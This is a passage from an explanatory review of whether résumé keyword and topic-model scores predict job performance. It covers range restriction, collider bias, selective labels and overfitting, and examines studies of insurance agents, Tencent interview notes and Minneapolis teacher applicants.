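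In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues support correction when a study has the necessary data, and they consider severe restriction uncommon in the studies they reviewed. The wider argument continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues including Oh, still supports using ability tests in hiring.

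The dispute matters less for résumé scores because it is mainly about tests that the employer didn't use when hiring. Many employers use résumé scores to decide whose application to read, and both sides accept that restriction can be severe when a score is used this way.

The table shows the 1998 and 2022 estimates for some common methods. The last column gives the value that about 90% of settings should exceed.

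| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaires with weights learned from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
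| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The estimate for cognitive ability has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. The estimates in the table are for overall job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) stress that ability tests also predict other outcomes. Sackett and colleagues agree that these tests are probably important for predicting how well people learn in training.

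Of these methods, biographical questionnaires are the most similar to a résumé model trained on performance data. Their correlation of 0.38 with performance shows that facts about someone's past can predict performance fairly well if researchers learn the weights from a large sample of workers. A keyword score whose weights a recruiter guessed isn't based on such data, and it may have more in common with years of experience, which has a correlation of 0.07.

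These figures are corrected, so comparing them with a raw correlation for a résumé score would be unfair. If that score has a raw correlation of 0.10 among people hired from the top fifth, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.65, its corrected validity is about 0.26.

### How hiring can reverse a relation

A score that predicts a higher chance of success among applicants can predict a lower chance among the people hired. Suppose half the applicants for a job have a certain keyword on their résumé and, independently, half do well in the interview. The chance of success in the job is 20%, plus 10 percentage points for the keyword and 30 for a strong interview. The employer hires everyone who has the keyword, a strong interview or both. The four groups below, one for each combination of keyword and interview result, are equal in size.

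| Applicants | Would succeed | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and strong interview | 60% | yes |
| Keyword and weak interview | 30% | yes |
| No keyword and strong interview | 50% | yes |
| No keyword and weak interview | 20% | no |

Among all applicants, 45% of those with the keyword would succeed, compared with 35% of those without it. Among the people hired, the figures are 45% and 50%. An analyst who had only the hires' records would conclude that the keyword predicts worse performance and might tell the employer to mark applicants down for it.

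The reversal happens because everyone hired without the keyword had a strong interview, while half of those hired with the keyword had a weak one. The comparison therefore mixes the small benefit of the keyword with the larger benefit of a strong interview. Statisticians call this collider bias. The simpler range restriction formula can't correct the reversal because it changes the size of a correlation but never its sign.

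If the employer kept the interview results, the analyst can compare people who interviewed equally well. Among hires with strong interviews, 60% of those with the keyword and 50% of those without it succeed, which gives the correct difference of 10 points. This works only if the records include everything that influenced hiring. A recruiter may have been impressed by a phone call but not recorded it.

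Li and colleagues found that, among applicants who got an interview, those with the characteristics screeners usually favoured were, if anything, slightly less likely to get the job. Screeners may have judged résumés badly, or they may have removed the weakest applicants so well that their preferences no longer distinguished those who remained. Interview results alone can't show which explanation is right.

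### Selective labels

In hiring, as in other settings with selective labels, decision-makers see results only for the people they selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

An employer wants to know P(Y | X), the chance that an applicant with résumé X will do well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance that an applicant with résumé X will do well given that someone decided to select that applicant.

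The success rate among interviewed applicants can differ greatly from the rate among all applicants. Li and colleagues imagine a model that would select 50 theatre majors. The company's screeners interviewed only five of them, who were better in ways the data don't show. If four of those five would do well in the job but only nine of the other 45 would, the model estimates a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 26%. If the best theatre majors take jobs elsewhere, the model will instead underestimate theatre majors as a group. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending in which tests on approved borrowers gave a misleading picture of how accurate credit models were for all applicants.

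Counting every applicant the employer rejected as a failure makes any score that agrees with past decisions look valid, whether or not those decisions were right. Collecting more data under the same hiring rule doesn't help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which every model under consideration accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. The decision-maker learns nothing about other types of applicant, no matter how many people it accepts.

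One remedy is to reweight the interviewed applicants, as Li and colleagues did. For example, an interviewed applicant who had only a 5% chance of an interview represents 20 similar applicants. This method assumes that screeners had no good reasons for their choices that are missing from the data, and that everyone the model might choose had some chance of an interview. Li and colleagues consider the first assumption plausible because screeners saw little beyond standardised application data. But screeners saw which university an applicant had attended, while the models were given only broader information, such as whether it was highly ranked.

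A selection model, a method developed by the economist James Heckman, allows for strengths that the data don't show. It first estimates each applicant's chance of being hired, then adds a term to the prediction of performance:

expected performance of a hired person = a + b × score + c × λ

λ is higher for hires who were unlikely to get the job, because they probably had some unrecorded strength that persuaded the employer. It is 1.75 for someone who had a 10% chance of being hired and 0.20 for someone who had a 90% chance. If c is 0.3 standard deviations of performance, then under the model, the expected performance of the unlikely hire is 0.53 standard deviations above what would be predicted from their score, compared with 0.06 for the likely hire.

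To separate b from c convincingly, researchers need a variable that affected hiring but not performance, such as the number of vacancies when the person applied. If busy months also meant worse training for new staff, the number of vacancies would be related to performance too and wouldn't qualify. Without such a variable, the result depends on assuming that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve. Researchers used a selection model for teacher applicants in Minneapolis.

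Another remedy is to compare screeners who differ in strictness. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to a strict screener and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict screener passes 100, of whom 20 do well, and the lenient one passes 150, of whom 26 do well. The 50 extra people produced six extra successes, so about 12% of these borderline applicants do well. The comparison doesn't show how people whom both screeners would reject would perform.

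It also assumes that screeners affect applicants' results only by passing or rejecting them, and that the lenient screener would pass everyone the strict one would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how the second assumption can fail, with an example about judges who rule on legal liability. In hiring terms, one screener passes 590 people, 570 of them good, and another passes 510, 330 of them good. The subtraction would imply that the 80 extra people included 240 extra good ones, which is impossible. The first screener is better at telling good applicants from bad ones. In a less extreme case, the answer would still be wrong but might look believable.

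Li and colleagues found that strict and lenient screeners seemed to rank applicants similarly. Even so, calculating a model's exact error rate from differences in screeners' strictness requires assumptions that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls "overly strong".

The 2018 paper on expert consistency suggests that if all screeners consistently reject a certain kind of applicant, a model can learn from their agreement, provided the agreement comes from expertise. Learning from agreement is risky in hiring because screeners may share a prejudice.

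The most convincing remedy is to hire some low scorers at random. The employer can then see how they perform and weight their results to represent all low scorers. This assumes that the choice is random, that enough of those chosen accept the job, and that managers give them the same training and support as everyone else. Cowgill's experiment with software engineers randomised interviews only among applicants whom the model had rated highly, so it didn't select low scorers at random.

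Hiring low scorers at random is expensive, and a small trial may not show whether the score predicts performance. If 45 of 100 high scorers and 7 of 20 randomly chosen low scorers succeed, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12 points, so the score could still be worthless.

### Overfitting and multiple testing

A résumé can supply thousands of possible predictors, such as individual words, while few employers have performance data on thousands of people in the same job. A model with that many predictors can fit accidents in the data. If a researcher uses ordinary regression to predict the performance of n workers from m useless variables, the model will on average appear to explain this share of the variation:

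expected R² = m ÷ (n − 1)

A regression fitted to 300 workers using 100 useless words would, on average, explain 100 ÷ 299, or 33%, of the variation in their performance by chance. The correlation between predicted and actual performance would then be about 0.58, higher than any estimate in the table above. Among new applicants, it would be about zero.

Researchers need to test a model on people whose data they didn't use to build it. In cross-validation, they divide the data into parts, train the model on all but one and test it on the remaining part, then repeat this until they have used every part for testing. The test is still biased if they use everyone's performance data to choose the most promising words before cross-validating the model.

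A test on later applicants is harder to pass because jobs and résumés change. Li and colleagues trained their first models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and used them on applications from 2018 and 2019. Campion warns that changing conditions can reduce a model's validity over time, so even a good result on held-out data may not last.

Testing many words separately causes a similar problem. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless word has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to predict performance. If a researcher tests 20 useless words independently, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing 40 useless words against five measures of performance produces 200 results, about 10 of which will be significant by chance.

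If a researcher tests 1,000 words unrelated to performance on 200 workers, the strongest correlation with performance will typically be about 0.24 by chance, positive or negative. That is larger than the average raw correlation for ability tests. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a researcher running 200 tests would require a p-value below 0.00025 instead of 0.05. This prevents most false discoveries but also hides many real but weak relations. It works only if the researcher counts every test, including those left out of the published paper.

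### Raters who know the score

A supervisor who knows that a new employee had a high résumé score may rate their work more generously. The score then correlates with the ratings even if it is unrelated to the quality of the work.

Suppose a score is unrelated to performance, but supervisors raise their ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation of performance for each standard deviation of the score. The score will correlate 0.24 with the ratings. If a researcher then corrects for unreliable ratings by dividing by √0.65, its apparent validity rises to 0.30, about the same as the 2022 estimate for ability tests. The correction makes the error larger because it treats the whole correlation as a link to performance.

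Knowing a résumé score could plausibly influence how people rate performance, since Cowgill found that screeners agreed with a model's choices much more often when they knew what it had chosen. Hiding the score from the people who rate performance prevents this direct effect. But if managers have already given high scorers better projects or more coaching, the score will appear to predict even sales figures and output counts. The high scorers do perform better in that case, but only because the company acted on the score.

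## Do keyword matches predict job performance?

Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, compared résumé keywords with sales for 10,765 agents whom a large US insurer hired between 2022 and 2025. An insurer can see within a few months whether a new agent sells anything, so the study could measure performance by sales instead of a supervisor's opinion. This study is the most direct evidence on résumé keywords and job performance, though it tests keywords one by one and not the usual match score.

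Shafiq linked each agent's profile in the applicant tracking system to the insurer's record of whether the agent was "producing", meaning that they had reached a set level of sales. Nine in ten of the agents who reached that level did so within 122 days. Shafiq therefore left out 403 agents who had neither reached it nor worked that long, and analysed the other 10,362, about a third of whom had reached it.

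The software had extracted 8,181 different skills from the profiles, an average of 27 per agent. Shafiq tested the 3,597 that appeared on at least five profiles, comparing the odds of producing for agents with and without each one. After a Bonferroni correction, no keyword predicted success and 30 predicted failure. The median odds ratio was 0.749, so the typical keyword was associated with about 25% lower odds of producing.

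Shafiq also grouped related terms into six categories that insurers often screen on.

| Category | Agents with it | Produced, with it | Produced, without it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance experience | 20.6% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 0.763 |
| Sales experience | 50.6% | 31.5% | 33.8% | 0.904 |
| Licence | 8.6% | 24.9% | 33.1% | 0.668 |
| Finance | 22.1% | 32.6% | 32.7% | 0.994 |
| Management | 72.2% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 0.882 |
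| Degree | 1.3% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 0.795 |

These differences are small. Expressed as a correlation, the relation with producing is about −0.05 for insurance experience and also for a licence.

Shafiq is the founder and chief executive of AI Synapse, which sells the insurer a behavioural score that competes with keyword screening. That is a reason to check the analysis closely, especially the results least favourable to keywords. Shafiq reports that requiring insurance experience would have excluded 2,863 agents who went on to produce and brought in $17.7 million of annual premium credit. But 79% of the agents lacked the insurance keywords, and turning away that many at random would have excluded nearly 2,700 producers. The insurer would also presumably have hired other people in place of those it turned away.

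### Why did most keywords look harmful?

The share of new agents who produced fell from 41.5% in 2022 to 21.1% in 2025, while the insurer more than doubled its hiring and hired many more people from one job board. If the software also extracted more skills from recent profiles, nearly every keyword would appear to predict worse performance, because agents with more keywords would tend to have been hired in later years, when a smaller share produced.

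Suppose the insurer hires 1,000 agents in each of two years, and a keyword makes no difference to sales in either year. The parser finds the keyword on 50 profiles in the first year and 150 in the second.

| Year | Produced, with the keyword | Produced, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 380 of 950 (40%) |
| 2025 | 30 of 150 (20%) | 170 of 850 (20%) |
| Both years together | 50 of 200 (25%) | 550 of 1,800 (31%) |

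The odds ratio for the two years combined is 0.76, almost exactly the median that Shafiq found, even though the keyword does not predict better or worse performance.

Shafiq raises this problem when discussing the number of skills on a profile. Agents with up to 10 skills produced 36.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% for those with more than 50. This might mean that long lists are padding, or just that recent profiles list more skills. The same doubt applies to the 3,597 individual keywords, because Shafiq tested them on all four years together.

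The evidence is stronger for insurance experience. Agents who had it did significantly worse within 2023 and within 2025, so the falling production rate can't fully explain the result. Agents with a licence had worse results within 2025. The relation for sales experience wasn't significant in any single year. Shafiq suggests that experienced agents bring habits and pay expectations from their old jobs and are harder to coach, which is plausible, but the study has no data on this.

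The way the insurer's recruiters chose agents could also have produced the negative relation. For years they had treated insurance experience as a requirement, yet four out of five agents they hired didn't have it on their profiles. If recruiters made exceptions only for people who impressed them in other ways, experience could look harmful among the hired agents even if it helped among applicants, as in the earlier example of a sign reversal.

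Neither explanation easily accounts for the most negative keywords. Only one of the 92 agents with "business development" on their profile produced. The odds ratios for "clinical experience" (164 agents) and "professional cleaning" (169 agents) correspond to production rates of about 6% and 9%, far below even the 2025 average. People from health care or cleaning may have taken the job as a stopgap and left early, but Shafiq had no data on who left and so couldn't distinguish them from agents who stayed and sold little. It is hard to believe that a background in business development almost rules out success in sales. The parser may have attached that term to a batch of profiles by mistake, and Shafiq lists parser errors among the study's limitations.

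The degree category shows how poorly a keyword can measure what it represents. Only 1.3% of agents matched it, and they produced slightly less often than the rest. Shafiq also had separate education data for 5,700 agents. Among them, the production rate rose from 18.1% for those who had finished only high school to 21.5% for those with a bachelor's degree and 23.9% for those with a master's. These differences may be due to chance, but they run in the opposite direction from the keyword result. The keyword probably missed most of the degrees.

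### What could the test have missed?

No keyword significantly predicted a higher production rate, but the Bonferroni correction was so strict that the test could easily have missed one that did. With 3,597 tests, a keyword needed a p-value below about 0.000014. If 100 agents had the keyword, their production rate had to be about 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, or roughly 53% instead of 33%. If the true difference were 10 points, the keyword would have passed about 2% of the time.

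The tested keywords appeared on about 75 profiles each on average, so few had a realistic chance of reaching statistical significance. A keyword on 1,000 profiles needed a difference of about 7 points. Shafiq acknowledges that a few weakly positive keywords might have reached significance under a less strict correction.

A looser test would have risked picking out keywords that looked useful only by chance. The strongest positive keyword on a reasonable number of profiles was "weddings". Of the 74 agents who had it, 47.3% produced, compared with 32.6% of the others (p = 0.010 before correction). If all 3,597 keywords were useless, about 18 would still show a benefit that significant by chance, so choosing agents because their profiles mention weddings would probably not help an insurer.

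Testing all the keywords together avoids much of this difficulty. Shafiq trained a model that used agents' keywords and source channel, such as a job board or a personal referral, to predict which agents would produce. In a cross-validated test on 7,055 agents hired from 2022 to 2024, the model's AUC was 0.558.

To compare this with other selection methods, we can convert it into a correlation. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the distance between the average producer and the average non-producer, in standard deviations, is:

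d = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. For 0.558 it is 0.146, so d is 0.21. The correlation also depends on p, the share of agents who produce:

r = d ÷ √(d² + 1 / [p(1 − p)])

With p at about 0.38, r is 0.10. If the insurer had sorted these agents by the model's predictions, about 42% of the top half and 34% of the bottom half would have produced. This relation is weak, but it is too strong to be due to chance in a sample of 7,055 agents.

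Even 0.10 may overstate how well keywords predict performance, since part of it could come from the source channel. The model also learned how much weight to give each piece of information and could count a keyword against an agent, whereas a match score only adds points. On this insurer's data, a score that rewarded insurance experience and a licence would have had a slight tendency to rank weaker agents above stronger ones.

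The vendor's own score did worse, with an AUC of 0.518 on the same agents, which converts to a correlation of about 0.03. Shafiq warns that even this may be too high because the scoring model may have learned from some of the same agents' results. Shafiq also reports that 33.7% of the 677 agents who had none of the six keyword categories but a behavioural score of at least 75 produced. That is about one percentage point above the average for all agents, a difference well within chance.

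A personality test from another company, the Predictive Index, reached 0.647, with a margin of error from about 0.56 to 0.73. But only 229 agents had usable results, and they all came from offices whose managers had chosen to take part. The study therefore gives employers little reason to replace keywords with the vendor's score, and only tentative evidence for the personality test.

Shafiq's claim that keyword screening fails systematically is too strong but partly supported. Among the agents this insurer hired, listing common keywords such as sales, finance and management experience was not associated with a worthwhile increase in the chance of producing, though changes over the years could be hiding a modest one. The data don't support requiring insurance experience. They also can't show that agents who list a skill are worse, and some rarer keywords could still be useful. The pattern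 might have been different among applicants the insurer rejected.

### Keywords in interviewers' notes

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Interviewer Post-interview Notes on Candidates' Job Outcomes*, tested a weighted keyword match at one of China's largest internet companies. One of the five researchers worked for Tencent. The text came from interviewers' notes about applicants, not from résumés, so the study is only indirect evidence about résumé screening. However, the terms and their weights came from a job analysis, an advantage that most employers' keyword matches lack.

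For each position, human resources staff and the head of the unit agreed on the capabilities the job required and gave each one a weight. The researchers' software then counted how often these capabilities appeared in the interviewer's notes:

score = Σ(weight × number of mentions) ÷ Σ(weights)

Suppose a support job requires communication (weight 3), patience (weight 2) and product knowledge (weight 1). If the notes mention communication twice, product knowledge once and patience never, the score is (3 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 6 = 1.17. Under this formula, longer notes tend to get higher scores, and "poor communication" counts as much as "excellent communication". Because the company hired everyone in the sample, Liu and colleagues assume that the comments were mostly favourable.

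The sample was 7,650 people who joined between July 2016 and July 2018. The match score correlated 0.04 with their supervisor's first performance rating and 0.06 with the number of promotions. After adjusting for age, education, the team's average rating and other factors, Liu and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher went with a rating about 0.02 points higher on the five-point scale. An employee whose notes matched the job two standard deviations better than average would be rated about 0.04 points higher.

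They say this relation supports their hypothesis because it is statistically significant. But in a sample this large, a relation can be significant and still be too small to help anyone choose between two applicants.

The researchers also counted how many different capabilities the notes mentioned. This count, which is closer to an ordinary keyword match score, correlated 0.04 with the ratings and 0.03 with promotions.

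Liu and colleagues also report that people with higher match scores were less likely to leave. But only 0.3% of the sample, about 25 people, left during the study, and the simple correlation between match score and leaving was −0.01.

Range restriction probably lowered all these figures, because everyone in the sample had passed the interview. But only extreme restriction could hide a strong relation. The company didn't hire only the top 5% of applicants by this score, but even if it had, correcting for that and for unreliable ratings would raise 0.04 only to about 0.13.

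The weak result for interviewers' notes shows that a good job analysis isn't enough to make keyword counting useful. Résumé keywords might still predict performance better than keywords in notes, because notes depend on the interviewer's habits as well as the applicant.

### What does listed experience tell an employer?

Many terms in job postings, such as "Zendesk" or "account management", refer to experience. Van Iddekinge and three co-authors wrote on the LSE business blog that more than 80% of online job advertisements in one analysis required or preferred experience. Yet the corrected correlation between experience and job performance was only 0.06 in their meta-analysis, discussed earlier, which covered several kinds of work, not just insurance.

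Experience may predict job performance so poorly because most measures record how much of it someone has, not how well they did the work. Experience may also transfer badly, since employers work differently and jobs with the same title can involve different tasks. Both problems apply to keywords. A résumé that lists "account management" gets the same credit whether the applicant gained clients or lost them.

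Older research seemed to show a stronger link between experience and performance, but much of it measured how long people had been in their current job. Workers who have spent five years with an employer know its products, customers and procedures, and some of their weaker colleagues have left. The findings can't be assumed to hold for an applicant's years with other employers, which are the only experience a recruiter can see on a résumé.

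More specific experience may be an exception. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that experience with particular tasks predicted performance in training, though only a few studies had measured it. A keyword for a task, such as "handled refund disputes", might therefore be a better predictor than a job title, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much better.

Similarly, a keyword can show that an applicant has a degree but not what they learned. *The Rating of Experience and Training* (Schneider, 1994) cites a review of 592 studies in which the average correlation between level of education and job performance was 0.13. A smaller review, of eight studies, found −0.04. Grades in the applicant's main subject had an average correlation of 0.35 with performance across 14 studies. Other reviewers found almost no relation between grades and success at work, partly because they measured success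 differently, such as by salary growth. Still, software that searches only for "bachelor's degree" ignores grades, which may be informative.

### Points for experience and proof of achievement

Public employers in the United States scored applications by hand long before they had software for it. Their methods show what an application can reveal when readers look for different things. Schneider, who worked for Pennsylvania's civil service commission, reviewed the research on these methods in a monograph that two firms helped pay to publish.

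The point method is the closest to keyword matching. A rater gives an applicant points for each month or year of relevant work and for each relevant course or degree, with more points for experience that looks closer to the job. Raters usually give nearly the same score because they are mostly counting. In four early studies, their agreement ranged from 0.76 to 1.00.

The behavioural consistency method relies on evidence of quality. Researchers first use a job analysis to find the behaviours, usually five to ten, that distinguish excellent workers from the rest. Applicants then describe their most significant achievements for each behaviour, and experts compare these descriptions with examples of better and worse answers.

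Two other methods fall in between. In one, applicants report where they learned each important skill. In the other, they report which of the job's tasks they have done and how independently. The table shows the results of a 1988 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, as Schneider reports them.

| Method | What earns a high score | Corrected correlation with performance | Studies | People |
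|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point method | Long and relevant experience and training | 0.11 | 81 | 6,362 |
| Task ratings | Having done the job's tasks | 0.15 | 10 | 991 |
| Skill ratings | Having acquired the necessary skills | 0.20 | 16 | 3,168 |
| Behavioural consistency | Impressive, relevant achievements | 0.45 | 15 | 1,148 |

The gap between 0.11 and 0.45 is large, but both figures include statistical corrections, and psychologists have since become more cautious about such corrections. In an earlier meta-analysis, the correlation for behavioural consistency was 0.24 before correction and 0.49 after. For the point method, a study of 52 job titles at the US Veterans Administration found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.10. The uncorrected correlation for behavioural consistency is still more than twice as high, though the two figures come from different jobs and employers.

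Schneider illustrates the difference with two employees who start the same job on the same day. Over three years, one does excellent work and introduces many improvements, while the other barely avoids being fired. When they apply for their next job, the point method gives them the same score. A keyword search would also score them equally if both listed the same duties.

Writing skill may explain part of the advantage. Applicants have to choose suitable achievements and describe them well, which could make the questionnaire partly a test of verbal ability. It also tests persistence, because many people who receive one never return it. Schneider advises against using the method for jobs that require neither verbal ability nor persistence.

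The estimated correlation between the task ratings and job performance depends on what counts as performance. An earlier meta-analysis put it at 0.32, but Schneider noticed that three of its nine studies had compared the ratings with colleagues' predictions of how well someone would do, rather than with how well they did. Without those three studies, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Schneider also repeats a flawed argument that ratings of skills can never correlate above 0.20 with performance, because the ratings correlate at most 0.40 with real skills, which correlate at most 0.50 with performance, and 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. As with agreement between software and recruiters, the two correlations alone don't set such a limit. In one of the jobs that Schneider cites, skill ratings correlated 0.41 with performance, although the sample had only 50 people.

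That result comes from *Validity of Three E&E Rating Methods* (Lyons, 1992), which compared the scores of 1,399 new US federal employees in ten jobs with supervisors' ratings of their work. The point method didn't predict performance in entry-level jobs or in jobs for fully trained staff. Overall, ratings of education and experience had moderate validity in the jobs for trained staff and none in the entry-level jobs. In two entry-level jobs, the correlations for skill ratings were 0.05 and 0.06. The government had used these scores to hire the people in the study, so range restriction would have lowered the correlations. Even so, it makes sense that past experience is least predictive for people who haven't had a chance to get any, and entry-level jobs often have the most applicants to screen.

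The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Evaluating Job Applicants* (2014) gives 0.11 as the validity of a résumé used by itself. This figure is identical to the one for the point method and probably comes from the same research. If so, it describes people awarding points for years and courses, not software matching words. The Board, a federal agency that reviews how the US government hires, advises against basing hiring decisions on unverified résumés.

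Employers still count keywords largely because it costs less than having experts score achievements. Studies cited by Schneider found that experts need between 2.5 and 12 minutes to score one set of achievements, so scoring the 2,000 applications that a large company can receive in a day would take between 83 and 400 hours. The Board suggests using achievements later in the process, once cheaper methods have reduced the number of applicants. Software could do some of the reading, as it did with the achievement essays in the study by Campion and colleagues, but a standard résumé seldom contains enough detail for this.

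### When is a required keyword justified?

Employers can justify some requirements without a validity coefficient. If the law requires a particular licence to drive a lorry, an employer can reject applicants who lack it, whether or not licensed drivers are better than average. The same reasoning applies to requiring Spanish for a support job in which callers speak only Spanish. Employers call such pass-or-fail conditions minimum qualifications.

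A study of the people hired can't show whether a requirement is worthwhile if the employer has always enforced it. If every driver hired has a licence, there are no unlicensed drivers to compare them with, so researchers can't calculate the correlation between having a licence and driving well. A weak relation with job performance among hires is therefore poor evidence against such a requirement.

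The employer still has to decide when an applicant needs the qualification. US states require insurance agents to have a licence, yet only 8.6% of the agents in Shafiq's study listed one on their profiles. Most of the others presumably got theirs after they were hired, so the insurer had no need to reject applicants who weren't licensed yet.

Searching for a keyword is also a bad way to check whether an applicant has a qualification. A nurse may write "RN" instead of "registered nurse", and someone who writes "studying for my licence" doesn't have one. A direct question works better, such as "Do you hold a current licence to drive heavy goods vehicles?" According to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, such questions are useful if a job analysis has shown that the qualification matters and the employer confirms the answers. The Board also recommends putting the questions in the job advertisement,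 so that people who don't qualify can decide not to apply.

Requiring experience is harder to justify than requiring a licence. The US government's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* state that an employer who relies on the content of past experience should be able to show how it relates to the job. "Five years in customer service" fails that test if people can learn similar work in six months. In their LSE article, Van Iddekinge and co-authors also warn of a legal risk. If women, disabled people or members of racial minorities have had fewer chances to gain the experience, requiring it may exclude more of them, and the requirement will be hard to defend because experience predicts performance so poorly.

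A justified requirement supports only a pass/fail test. Suppose a job has four conditions that every employee must meet, and the posting lists another 16 terms the manager would like to see. Rejecting people who fail any of the four conditions can be reasonable. Ranking the rest by how many of the 16 terms their résumés mention assumes that someone with 14 will do better work than someone with 10, and none of these studies found evidence for that.

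## Do topic-model scores predict job performance?

We don't know whether topic-model scores predict job performance, because nobody seems to have published a study that compares the scores of applicants' résumés with how well they later did the job. Schiller's topic search found CVs that looked suitable, but it had no performance data. *Joint Representation Learning with Relation-Enhanced Topic Models* describes a model that learns topics from records of successful job interviews. Such records can show what interviewers liked, but not whether the people they liked did good work.

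The closest evidence comes from two studies that turned the text of job applications into numbers using methods other than topic models, then followed the people who were hired. One studied schoolteachers in Minneapolis and the other trainee officers in the US Air Force. A third study applied LDA, the topic model described earlier, to real CVs, but used it to predict personality rather than job performance.

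### Comparing past jobs with teaching

*Using machine learning to translate applicant work history into predictors of performance* (Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues, 2019) examines 16,071 applicants for teaching jobs in Minneapolis's public schools. The district hired 2,225 of them, according to the University of Minnesota. The university's business school and the US Department of Education paid for the research.

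In a 2018 conference abstract, Sajjadiani and colleagues describe how they measured the relevance of each applicant's past work to teaching, even for applicants who had never been teachers. They first used a naive Bayes classifier to match each past job, based on its title and description, to an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation needs.

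This kind of classifier multiplies how common an occupation is by the probability of each word in descriptions of that occupation. Suppose tutors and warehouse workers are equally common. "Taught" makes up 2% of the words in tutors' job descriptions and 0.1% in warehouse workers', while "shifts" makes up 0.2% and 1%. For a description containing both words, the word probabilities multiply to 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004 for tutor and 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 for warehouse worker, so the classifier gives "tutor" a probability of 80%. LDA finds its own themes in the text, whereas this classifier takes its occupations from O*NET and learns only which words go with each.

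The researchers then calculated how far each past occupation was from teaching:

distance = √Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the O*NET rating of characteristic i for teaching, and yᵢ is the rating for the past occupation. With made-up ratings for instructing, speaking and physical strength, teaching might be (6, 5, 1), tutoring (6, 4, 1) and warehouse work (2, 2, 5). The distance from teaching is then 1 for tutoring and 6.4 for warehouse work. The researchers then averaged the distances of all the applicant's past jobs, giving more weight to recent jobs and those held longer. If the tutoring job had a weight of 0.8 and the warehouse job 0.2, the average would be 2.1. A shorter distance means more relevant experience.

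This measure is the closest thing to a topic-model score that anyone has tested against performance, because it also compares a profile of the applicant with a profile of the job. An applicant who "ran reading sessions for seven-year-olds" can get credit for that experience without using the word "teacher". But the measure can't distinguish a good tutor from a bad one, because both have the same occupation code. The formula also ignores whether a past job required more or less of a skill than the new one, so a job that required more speaking than teaching does is as "distant" as one that required less by the same amount.

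The application form also asked applicants why they had left their previous jobs. The researchers sorted a small sample of the answers by hand into four groups: involuntary departures, escaping a bad job, moving to a better one, and other reasons. They trained a classifier on these examples and used it to sort the rest. In their slides, they call these groups "topics", but people defined them in advance, so this isn't topic modelling either.

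### What predicted good teaching?

Slides that Sajjadiani and colleagues prepared in January 2019, before the article came out, give separate results for four outcomes: value-added (how much a teacher's students improve on tests), experts' classroom observations, students' evaluations and how soon the teacher left. The first three columns of the table show regression coefficients, which appear to be in standard deviations. The last column shows hazard ratios, so 0.94 means a teacher was 6% less likely to leave at any given time.

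| Predictor | Value-added (866 teachers) | Expert observations (1,728) | Student evaluations (1,342) | Leaving (2,225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of past work | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| Left jobs for better ones | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Left jobs to escape bad ones | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.14 | 1.06 |
| Stayed longer in past jobs than is usual | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Years of work experience | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 1.05 |
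| Spelling accuracy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.03 |

The published abstract says that relevant experience was "linked to positive work outcomes", which slightly overstates the results. Relevance had a modest positive relation with students' test results, a weaker one with expert observations and a slightly negative one with students' evaluations. If the district had used only students' evaluations to measure performance, it might have concluded that relevant experience didn't help.

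Relevance still predicted performance better than years of experience did, which fits earlier evidence that the amount of experience is a weak predictor of how well someone will work. According to the University of Minnesota, former teachers didn't tend to perform better than people with experience in similar jobs. If so, a keyword search for "teacher" would have excluded applicants who were just as good, and a measure of similarity could have found them.

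Reasons for leaving past jobs predicted performance more consistently. People who had left to escape bad jobs did worse on all three measures of teaching, and those who had moved to better jobs did better on all three. But this information came from a question on the application form. Résumés hardly ever say why someone left a job, so software that has only a résumé can rarely use the study's most consistent predictor, whether it scores keywords or topics.

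### How much did the model help?

Sajjadiani and colleagues could observe the teaching only of people the district had hired, so they used a selection model to account for this. Such a model requires a variable that affects hiring but not performance. They used the number and quality of each applicant's competitors, since a mediocre applicant is more likely to get a job when the competition is weak. This is a sensible choice, but it could fail if the most popular vacancies were at schools where teaching is easier, because competition would then be related to performance too.

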